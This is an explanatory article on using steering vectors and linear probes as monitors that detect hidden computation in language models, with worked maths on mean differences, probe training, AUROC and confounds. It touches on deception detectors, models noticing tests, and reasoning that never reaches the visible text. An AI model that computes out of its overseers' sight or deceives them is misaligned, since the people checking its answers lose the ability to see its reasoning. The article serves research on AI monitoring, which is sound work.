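# Steering vectors and linear probes as detectors of hidden computation in language models

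## What hidden computation is and what a detector has to show

Hidden computation is work in a language model's internal activations that affects its answer but that nobody can read in the text it writes. To find it, researchers have to examine the activations. Two of the simplest tools for this are the steering vector, which began as a way to change a model's behaviour, and the linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Each reduces several thousand activation values to one score.

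### A sum with no working

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tests DeepSeek V3, a large model whose weights anyone can download, on hundreds of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, about 7,000 numbers long in DeepSeek V3. At the start, this list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. The lists then pass through a series of layers, about 60 in this model, and each layer reads them and adds its output to them. Within a layer, the attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so whatever the model has stored about Mozart can reach the end of the question. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final token's list into a score for every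 token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

An activation is the list of numbers a language model computes at one layer for one token. DeepSeek V3 computes roughly five million such numbers for a question of a dozen tokens, but the reader sees only the answer, for example "128".

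Mozart died at 35, so a person would write down 35 and then add. A model can do the same if the prompt lets it: it writes "Mozart died at 35, and 35 + 93 = 128", each written token becomes input for the next, and a human can check the steps. This written working is a chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues made DeepSeek V3 answer at once, with no working, and it still got 54% of such questions right. (They were after something further, namely whether meaningless filler tokens between question and answer raise that figure.)

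Newer models do this more reliably. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, and each gave the right sum in all 128 attempts. Chained questions are harder because the result of one lookup determines what to look up next ("What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?"). GPT-4 got 9.7% of those right. With filler tokens to help, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%.

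Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, call much the same thing "invisible reasoning". They define it as consequential computation in a model's internal representations that leaves no interpretable trace in the output tokens. The word "consequential" is needed because a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025), and nearly all of them go unwritten, including those that keep its grammar correct. The cases worth detecting are steps that a person checking the answer would want to see written down, such as the 35.

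The 35 is hidden from someone who has only the text, but perhaps not from someone who has the activations. The word "hidden" also doesn't imply that the model is concealing something, since DeepSeek V3 left out its working because the experimenters did not allow it.

A correct answer to the Mozart question is enough to show that some computation took place, provided the model has not memorised that exact sum, so a detector is hardly needed. In other cases, the output gives no evidence of the computation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such case in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Its researchers told Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Claude's output was just the sentence, but a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to write found "nine" in Claude's activations and, at later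 layers, "seven".

### Presence, content and use

In that copying task, a detector could be used to find out whether the model is doing any arithmetic at a given moment (presence), which number it has reached (content), or whether anything it writes depends on that number (use). These questions need different evidence, but people often conflate them and report a good result on one as though it settled the others.

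To show that a hidden computation is present, a detector has to score higher on runs where the computation happens than on runs where it doesn't. These runs are hard to label correctly. A researcher can label them by instruction ("copy this" or "copy this and do the sum"), but the model may not do the sum when told to, and it may compute something besides the copying even when told only to copy. The detector may also pick up the difference in wording between the two instructions instead of the computation.

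A single score along one direction suits detecting whether hidden computation is present, but identifying the computed value takes a set of directions, such as one for each candidate digit, or a different kind of tool. It also requires checking where the value came from. Finding 93 in the activations of the Mozart question shows very little, since 93 is in the prompt. Finding 128 seems much stronger evidence, but a probe trained to output the sum could do the addition itself from separate representations of 35 and 93, because a linear probe computes a weighted sum.

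*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) compared prompts that differ in a single token. Every token Merin varied left a trace in the activation at the end of the prompt, even a colour word in a sentence unrelated to the question. A probe that seems to read a computed value may therefore be reading the inputs. A probe can also miss information that is present. When a digit was copied from the question, comparing near-identical prompts recovered it from the activation at the last token in 79% to 96% of cases across four models. The best ordinary probe, which used one prompt at a time and was trained on 45,000 questions, recovered it in no more than 52%.

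Use is the hardest of the three to show, because reading a model's internal values cannot establish it. Anthropic compares a value that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test whether a value is used, one has to change it and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a pattern for it appears partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

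A model can use a value at one token but not at another. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which never name the country. At an earlier token, overwriting the part of the activation that encodes the country switched the answer to match the new country 79 percentage points more often than overwriting a random part did. At the last token, a probe could still read the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire activation there did not change the answer. A monitor reading the last token would identify the country correctly but wrongly suggest that the model was using it there. I don't see how the probe's accuracy alone could have revealed this, since it was close to perfect.

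### From an activation to an alarm

Steering vectors and linear probes both use a direction, which is a list of weights with one weight for each number in an activation. The projection score is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its matching weight. For example, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (3, 2) give a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. With real activations, the sum has thousands of terms.

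Now suppose a model copies a sentence nine times. In four runs it also does a silent sum, and the scores are 3.4, 2.6, 1.9 and 0.8. In the other five it only copies, and the scores are 2.2, 1.1, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. (These numbers are invented.) To turn scores into alarms one needs a threshold, and every choice of threshold trades missed cases against false alarms:

| Threshold | True positive rate (runs with the sum that it flags) | False positive rate (runs without the sum that it flags) |
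|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2 of 4, or 50% | 0 of 5, or 0% |
| 1.5 | 3 of 4, or 75% | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| 0.7 | 4 of 4, or 100% | 2 of 5, or 40% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. Google's teaching page *Classification* describes the AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the run with the sum scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

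AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can be high even when the alarm is useless. A change of prompt format might add 5 to all nine scores. The AUROC would still be 0.85, but a threshold of 1.5 would then flag every run. This matters for cross-task generalisation, which is performance on a task that wasn't used to build the detector or set its threshold.

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of deception detectors, uses a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses. At that rate, if 100 of 100,000 responses contained the target and the detector caught 75 of them, it would also flag about 1,000 ordinary responses.

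A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 ranks the examples backwards. In *The Geometry of Lies*, such a detector scores honest answers higher than lies. Reversing the sign of its scores fixes this, but only someone with labels for the new task can know to do so.

### Two ways to get a direction

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs to push its behaviour toward some property. According to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey et al., 2026), the most common way to compute one is the mean difference, which is the average activation over prompts with the property minus the average over prompts without it.

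A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations with known labels to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations. It reads the activations without changing the model.

A steering vector can score activations as well as push them. It has one number for each number in an activation, so a projection score can be computed along it just as with a probe's weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use each direction in both ways in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The score should carry some information, because the mean difference runs from the average of the examples without the property to the average of those with it. Among the examples used to compute it, those with the property must therefore score higher on average. Whether the two groups also separate cleanly depends on how widely each one spreads, which a probe can take into account.

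Researchers already use steering vectors this way. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) takes the mean difference in activations between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, scales it, and applies it as a linear probe. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a trained probe to predict whether a model will call an external tool, and a mean-difference vector to steer it toward or away from calling one. The vector comes from activations recorded before the model had written any reasoning. Wu et al. (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that scores a range of methods, including trained probes and mean-difference vectors, separately on concept detection and steering.

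Most of this evidence concerns truthfulness, sentiment or deception rather than hidden computation. Sadeghi and Becker used true and false answers and positive and negative restaurant-style reviews, where a reader can see the property in the text. Deception is closer to hidden computation because a lie can look like an honest answer, but a label of "lie" or "honest" still doesn't include an intermediate value like Mozart's 35. In the copying task, the model can write the same sentence whether or not it is also doing the sum. The signal may also be small, since Anthropic estimates that the silent, word-like patterns it studied make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Results on truthfulness or deception therefore bear on hidden computation only by analogy, so they give a reason to try a method on it but don't show how well the method will work.

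## How a steering vector is made from activation differences

Building a steering vector for the silent sum in the copying task takes two sets of prompts, one that asks for the sum as well as the copying and one that asks only for the copying. A researcher runs the model on every prompt, records the activation at one chosen layer and token, and averages the activations within each set. If μ₁ is the average with the property and μ₀ the average without it, the steering vector is

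v = μ₁ − μ₀

Often the researcher then normalises v by dividing it by its length, so that vectors for different properties have the same size. Here is the whole calculation for three prompts per set, with invented activations of only two numbers each:

| Pair | Copy and do the sum | Copy only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (6, 5) | (2, 1) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (2, 7) | (0, 2) | (2, 5) |
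| Average | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8).

Each prompt in the table has a partner that uses the same sentence. With N such pairs, averaging and then subtracting gives the same result as subtracting within each pair and then averaging:

μ₁ − μ₀ = (1/N) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/N) Σ hᵢ⁻ = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the two activations of pair i. Shuffling the partners would therefore leave v unchanged. Matching helps because it puts the same sentences into both sets, so whatever the sentences contribute cancels. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) does this for pairs of words. Its prompts for "bank" and "treasury" share clues that fit both, such as money and finance, and differ in clues such as "teller" and "bonds".

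We can write the activation difference for pair i as s + c + eᵢ, where s comes from the hidden sum, c from anything else that always differs between the two prompts, and eᵢ from details specific to that pair. As the number of pairs N grows, the average of the eᵢ shrinks (how quickly depends on how much the eᵢ vary), but c stays the same size. In the copying task, c includes the effect of the words that instruct the model to do a sum. This makes c a confound, meaning a feature that varies with the label but isn't the property of interest.

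Sometimes there are examples of a property but no matching set without it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had this problem with behaviours such as backtracking in a model's written reasoning, and subtracted the average over their whole dataset instead. In the simplest case, where a fraction p of the dataset has the property, this gives

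μ₁ − [pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is the same direction at a shorter length. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a vector for a single noun in a similar way, by recording the activation at that noun and subtracting the average over a list of nouns.

Subtracting a general average is called centring, and it matters because activations from different prompts have a lot in common. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) took prompts containing an instruction and worked examples, and compared the activation at the last token with the activation from the final question and unfinished answer alone. They used cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.77 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B. Without centring, an average activation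 would mostly reflect the shared ending of the prompts.

### One pair, many pairs, or a principal component

The simplest version of the method uses one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", padded the shorter prompt so that both had the same number of tokens, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They call this activation addition, and it can steer well. Adding a vector made from "weddings" minus a blank prompt at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. A one-pair vector has a drawback as a detector, though, because the eᵢ are not averaged out. For example, a vector made from one silent sum would also encode the particular numbers in that sum.

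In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged activation differences over hundreds of prompt pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same two-option question, one followed by "A" and the other by "B", and the activation was recorded at that letter. If the behaviour of interest were always option A, the vector would include the difference between the letters, but this difference cancels when the behaviour is option A in half the questions and B in the rest. Balancing the letters matters because the activations in their data always separated by letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

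Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used the leading principal component of the differences instead of their mean, typically with 5 to 128 examples or pairs. The leading principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and this can be the wrong direction. For example, the three differences in the table above all point roughly the same way, but they vary around their average mainly along (0.71, −0.71), almost at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the extreme case, in which all the differences are identical and no leading component exists because they don't vary.

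This objection applies less to the procedure that Zou and colleagues describe. They reverse the sign of every other difference, or pair examples at random without using labels, so the differences point both ways along the property and the property becomes a main source of variation. Reversing the second difference in the table gives a leading component of about (0.62, 0.78), close to the mean difference. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so some labelled examples are needed to determine which direction means the property is present.

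Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to every hᵢ⁻ brings these activations closer to their partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector would. In their steering tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction was 86% with the mean difference, 64% with the principal component and 79% with the weights of a trained classifier. The proof concerns moving activations from one group to the other, so it doesn't establish that the mean difference is best at telling the groups apart.

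### Adding the vector and reading it

A researcher steers the model by replacing an activation h with h + αv during its computation. α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the property. The vector can be added at a different token position from the one where the activations were recorded, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, recorded activations at the answer letter and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

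To use a steering vector for detection, the researcher computes the projection score v · h without changing the model's activations. Panickssery and colleagues made this kind of measurement on Llama 2's reply to a request for help with hacking a friend's Instagram account. The words "I cannot help" had a positive component along their refusal vector, and the words describing the hack had a negative one. Unlike hidden computation, that refusal was visible in the text.

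A long activation can have a large dot product with v even if it points only partly along v. Cosine similarity corrects for length, but it depends on the origin. In the table, the copy-only activations have cosines of 0.60, 0.89 and 0.80 with v, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the model computed a sum. Subtracting the average of all six activations, (2.5, 3), makes those three cosines negative and leaves the other three positive. Centring can change the ranking by cosine, but it lowers every dot product by the same amount (3.9 with the normalised vector), so the dot product's AUROC stays the same.

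Centring can also remove the signal. Brauer and colleagues look for intermediate values at filler tokens with the logit lens, which uses the model's output layer to turn an intermediate activation into vocabulary scores. They then subtract the average across questions to remove artefacts and keep what is specific to each question, such as the value 35 for a question about Mozart. If every question requires a hidden sum, this subtraction would also remove any general sign that the model is calculating, so it is better suited to finding what the model is calculating than to testing whether it is calculating at all.

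The simplest threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two groups. In the table these averages are 6.4 and 1.4, so the threshold is 3.9. This works well when the groups are equally common and equally spread out. For a rare target, a researcher can choose a low false positive rate and set the threshold so that only that share of labelled runs without hidden computation scores above it. Some published accuracies don't use a threshold. In their tests on probability, risk and monetary value, Zou and colleagues scored two examples at a time and counted how often the right one scored higher, but a monitor has to judge each run by itself.

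Choices such as a steering vector's layer and sign need to be made on data separate from the test set. In one of their truthfulness tests, Zou and colleagues chose the layer and sign using 25 validation examples, and their procedure normalises test activations with values from the training data. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* likewise fixes the vector, layer, position and strength before scoring any test format. A researcher who subtracts the test set's average from the activations uses information that wouldn't be available to a monitor when the first run arrives.

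### Which layer and which token

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each layer's vector on 50 held-out questions. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the effect was largest around layer 13 of 32. Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much each layer's vector would change the next-token prediction, and ruled out early layers whose vectors mostly reflected which token the model had just read. Both methods find the best layer for steering. A different layer may be best for detection, where the natural test is how well the scores separate labelled runs. Each layer also needs its own detection threshold, because activation vectors generally get longer from layer to layer.

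The choice of token can matter as much. Ye and colleagues built vectors from three kinds of text, either from the last token or from an average over all tokens, and measured how often the steered model showed the target behaviour in readable text. Averaged over three models, the success rates were:

| Text that supplied the activations | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48% | 33% |
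| Prompt and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The answer-only text gave the worst vectors, even though it shows the behaviour most plainly. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the model is about to produce the behaviour at the end of the prompt, while later activations partly reflect what it has already written. They found the same pattern with tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", where vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included the answer, "small". These results are about steering, but they give some reason to look for hidden computation before the answer appears.

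Zou and colleagues tested detection at two positions in a prompt that asks how much happiness a scenario contains. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy was 79% at the last token and 77% at the word "happiness". When they added a misleading opinion to the prompt, accuracy fell to 68% at the last token but only to 75% at "happiness". The last token gathers information from the whole prompt, including distractions.

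Hidden computation may be spread over several tokens. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts over a row of dots, Brauer and colleagues found the first number mainly at the first few dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. A detector that reads only the final dot could miss the lookups of both numbers. Averaging over the dots includes those positions but can weaken the signal relative to the noise. If a step raises the score by s at only two of ten dots, it raises the average by 0.2s, while averaging ten independent noise values makes the noise about 3.2 times smaller. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.63 times what it was at either of those two dots. If all ten dots carried the signal, averaging would make the ratio about 3.2 times higher.

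Baherwani and colleagues found something closer to that second case in Qwen3-235B. Copying activations at a single token from a helpful filler sequence into an unhelpful one wasn't enough to transfer the benefit, so the useful signal seemed to be spread over the sequence. Brauer and colleagues used different tasks and filler, so the two results don't conflict. Together, the results suggest scoring each position separately before deciding whether to average.

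### Contrasts for hidden computation

A natural contrast is the same filler with and without a question before it. One set of prompts has "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" followed by a hundred dots, and the other has only the dots. Recording activations at the dots keeps the tokens identical. But removing the question also moves the dots to earlier positions, removes the names and numbers that attention would carry into them, and leaves the model with no answer to prepare. A model that read the question but computed nothing could therefore produce much of the same vector.

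A closer control would replace the question with a statement of similar length, such as "Someone mentioned the age at which Mozart died plus 93." This keeps the names and roughly the same positions, although the model might still retrieve Mozart's age at death, 35. Another option is to put the dots before the question. The model cannot work on the question at those dots because the question comes later, and Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed there didn't improve accuracy. But the dots' positions would again differ between the two prompts, and only one set of dots would follow a question.

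The difference between a model's activations at the answer token with and without filler also reflects changes other than hidden computation. In DeepSeek V3, adding filler reduced the answer token's attention to the question at layer 40 from 15.8% to 3–4%. Baherwani and colleagues report that filler consisting of word lists, such as animals and colours, made Qwen3.5-397B abandon its short answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication dropped from about 91% to nearly zero. In another multiplication test, with Qwen3-235B, they found that filler still helped when the filler tokens couldn't attend to anything before them. That benefit can't have come from work on the question at the filler tokens, so a rise in accuracy isn't a reliable label for such work.

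Another way to make a steering vector is to contrast easy and hard questions that share a format. "What is 35 plus 93?" and "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" have the same answer, but only the second requires a lookup. A vector made from many such pairs would reflect the lookup, but also the mention of a person, the extra length, the absence of the first number from the prompt, and probably the model's lower confidence. Harder questions don't guarantee more computation. Qwen3-235B got very few of Baherwani and colleagues' problems with five to seven nested operations right, and filler didn't help, so the model may mostly be guessing on a "hard" set like that.

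*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) computes a vector for an instruction by subtracting activations for inputs without the instruction from activations for the same inputs with it. The same method could produce a vector for "work out the sum silently", but that vector would also reflect the instruction's wording and length, and whatever accompanies following instructions in general. If the other inputs instead included an instruction to ignore the same sum, the subtraction would cancel some of this.

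Models don't always follow instructions to work silently. If a fraction q of the "silent" runs contain no silent work, the average difference is about (1 − q)s + c. The part due to the computation shrinks from s to (1 − q)s, while the part due to the instruction, c, stays the same. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 examples and an instruction not to reason in words, and it wrote filler as intended in 71% of attempts. If models followed a silent-work instruction at a similar rate, the vector would lose about 29% of s.

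*COMPASS* (2026) describes an earlier method, fractional reasoning, that steers with the difference in activations between a prompt for a direct answer and a prompt for a chain of thought. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that chain-of-thought prompting changes both the visible text and how computation is allocated. Recording activations before the model writes anything keeps the written steps out of them, but they could still reflect a plan to write at length. It's also unclear which way the vector should point, since the prompt for a direct answer is the one that forces the model to work without writing out its steps.

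Ye and colleagues tested a tighter form of matching called tail subtraction. They remove the instruction and examples from each prompt, leaving only the final question and unfinished answer, and subtract the activation for this shortened prompt from the activation for the full one. Compared with using ordinary negative prompts, this raised the steering success of vectors built from averages from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 58% to 73% in Qwen and from 35% to 55% in Llama. Applied to silent work, tail subtraction would cancel the question and the answer format but not the instruction, which is the one thing that differs by design.

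Sorting runs by outcome avoids that difference in wording. *COMPASS* takes its direction from the model's outcome labels, and a researcher could also give every question the same format and subtract the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The vector would then also reflect differences in question difficulty, name familiarity and number size, because easier questions, familiar names and smaller numbers make right answers more likely. It may also miss part of the computation. When DeepSeek V3 got two-fact sums wrong, Brauer and colleagues still found both numbers at the filler tokens, and only the sum was missing. Since both groups contain the lookups, the subtraction would largely cancel them and keep the addition.

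## How a linear probe is trained and why it points elsewhere

A researcher can train a linear probe for the copying task on the same runs, with and without the silent sum. Training fits the probe's weights to the individual activations, so the weights depend on the spread within each set as well as on the two averages that determine the mean difference. The probe can therefore point in a very different direction from the mean difference.

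### Logistic regression on activations

The usual way to train a probe is logistic regression. For an activation h, the probe takes the projection score along its weights w and adds a constant b:

z = w · h + b

The constant doesn't affect how the runs rank. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score z into an estimated probability that the run contains the sum. A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%.

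Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss. The loss is −log p for a run with the sum and −log(1 − p) for a run without it. A score of 2 therefore gives a loss of 0.13 if the run contains the sum and 2.13 if it doesn't.

Suppose training starts with every weight at zero and takes repeated small steps that lower the loss. Each run contributes (y − p)h to a step, where y is 1 for a run with the sum and 0 for a run without it. At the start p is 0.5 for every run, so if the two sets are the same size, the contributions average to (μ₁ − μ₀)/4, and the first step points exactly along the mean difference. After that, runs that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly contribute almost nothing, so the harder runs determine how the weights change. Im and Li warn that these later steps can move the weights far from the mean difference, especially when there are few examples.

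Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, (β/2)‖w‖², to the average loss. This is L2 regularisation, and β sets its strength. A very large β keeps every weight near zero and every p near 0.5, so by the same calculation the fitted direction stays close to the mean difference. A small β lets the probe fit finer details of the training runs, including accidental ones.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try several values of β and keep the one with the highest accuracy on separate validation data. Across six models and six datasets, on properties such as sentiment and sarcasm, tuning β this way raised accuracy at the best layer by about 3 percentage points over a fixed β. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a study of misaligned reasoning in models that reason in activations instead of words, uses a fixed C = 1. C equals 1/(β × the number of training examples), so the same setting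 means β = 0.01 with 100 examples but 0.0001 with 10,000.

Both of these studies first standardise the activations by subtracting each number's training average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty applies equally to all the numbers. This also changes the probe's direction. With a large β, the weights follow the mean difference of the standardised activations. Converting them back to the original units leaves each entry of the mean difference divided by that number's variance. Even a heavily penalised probe therefore gives more weight than the mean difference does to numbers that vary little.

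Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on a property closer to hidden computation. They copied each activation from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether the model then answered correctly. One chain of thought supplied about 200 strongly correlated activations, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training data into the test set. To avoid this, the researchers kept all activations from a question together, divided the questions into five groups, and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. They also chose β using only those four groups. Only 17% of the activations in one model and 28% in the other led to a correct answer, so the researchers balanced the classes in the training data by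 discarding failures. They kept the natural proportions in the test data.

### More dimensions than examples

An activation in DeepSeek V3 has about 7,000 numbers, while a researcher studying silent sums might have only 300 labelled runs. Requiring the probe to give a particular score on each run produces 300 equations with about 7,000 unknown weights. Unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others, these equations have a solution for any set of labels, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training runs is therefore not evidence that the model computes a sum.

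*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression, with no penalty and far more dimensions than examples, classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts in the study. The loss then has no minimum, because if w and b separate the classes perfectly, doubling both raises the probability given to every correct label and lowers the loss. The weights can therefore grow without limit.

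The direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. This direction depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap, so a few unusual or mislabelled runs can have a large effect on it. An L2 penalty gives the weights a finite solution, but the only way to tell whether that solution detects anything is to test it on runs outside the training set.

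### The Fisher discriminant

With enough data, the probe's direction depends on how activations vary within each class. Suppose the activations in both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each number within a class, and the other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together. If Δμ is the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀, logistic regression approaches

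w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

which is the Fisher discriminant.

No other direction has a higher AUROC on such data. To see why, take one random run from each class. The difference between their scores has average w · Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the chance that the run with the property scores higher is

AUROC = Φ( w · Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below x. The fraction is largest when Σw points along Δμ, and solving for w gives the discriminant.

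In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and the mean difference is Δμ = (2, 1). Within each class, the two numbers are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 0.25, so Σ = diag(4, 0.25). Multiplying Δμ by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry by the corresponding variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

| Direction | Weights | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation of scores within a class | AUROC |
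|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 1) | 5 | 4.03 | 0.81 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.5, 4) | 5 | 2.24 | 0.94 |

The average scores are equally far apart in both rows, but scores along the mean difference are much noisier. Most of that noise comes from the first number. The second number alone would give an AUROC of 0.92, which is higher than the AUROC of the mean difference. The two directions are 56 degrees apart.

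*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with real activations, in which two classes overlap considerably along the mean difference but a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

The discriminant requires the inverse of Σ, which is hard to estimate. For an activation of 7,000 numbers, Σ has about 24.5 million distinct entries. An estimate of Σ from 300 runs has no inverse, because the runs' deviations from their class averages span at most 298 dimensions. In the other 6,700 or so, the estimated variance is zero.

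Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by adding a constant λ to every variance:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When λ is very large, it swamps the differences between the variances and leaves the mean difference. When λ is close to zero and Σ has an inverse, the result is close to the discriminant. In the example:

| λ | Second weight divided by first | AUROC |
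|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 8 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Very large (mean difference) | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Any λ above zero lowers the AUROC here because the example uses the true Σ. When Σ is instead estimated from 300 runs, a tiny λ puts almost all the weight on the part of Δμ in the dimensions where the training runs show no variation. Every training run in a class then gets nearly the same score, which looks like perfect detection, but new runs do vary in those dimensions. A larger λ limits how much the detector relies on variances that look small only in the training runs.

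The right λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class, which was about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma. Comparing AUROC across the two models at the same raw λ would therefore mean little. Their best detectors had λ near τ.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses another family of directions that also includes principal components. Each member is the direction w of length 1 that maximises R²Vᵞ for a given γ, where R² is the squared correlation between the score and the label, and V is the variance of the score over both classes. Setting γ to 0 gives the discriminant, and 1 gives the mean difference. As γ grows further, the direction approaches the leading principal component of the activations, which does not depend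 on the labels.

In the example, with equally common classes, R² is 0.2 for the first number and 0.5 for the second, so the second predicts the label better. But the first number's variance over both classes is 5 and the second's is 0.5, so R² times variance is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The mean difference gives the first number more weight because it varies more, even though it is a worse predictor.

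### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the two directions with an example from brain recordings. One sensor records a signal plus interference from the heartbeat, s + d, and another records only the interference, d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s, so the weights that extract the signal, which the paper calls a filter, are (1, −1). The signal changes only the first reading, so its pattern, the way it shows up in the data, is (1, 0).

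The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, though it contains none of the signal. Likewise, a probe for silent sums could put a large weight on a number that encodes only sentence length, because subtracting that number removes the effect of length from the others. Standardising alone can't give the second sensor any weight, because the mean difference for that sensor is zero and rescaling doesn't change that.

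A filter can be converted into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data over both classes:

a ∝ Σₓw

For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is always a multiple of the mean difference. In the two-number example, the direction (0.5, 4) has a pattern that is a multiple of (2, 1). With a penalty or a positive λ, the pattern matches the mean difference only approximately. For example, when λ = 1, the direction (1, 2) has the pattern (4, 1).

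Adding a penalty during training doesn't turn a filter into a pattern either. Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 sensors with a known pattern. Logistic regression weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern without a penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlation to at least 0.96 in both cases.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found an even larger separation in language models. They converted the weights of 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, into patterns. These patterns were almost identical to the mean differences, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The median cosine similarity between the weights and their patterns was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. A large angle between a probe and a steering vector is therefore no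 evidence that they detect different properties, because the probe may respond to the same change in the activations while cancelling other variation.

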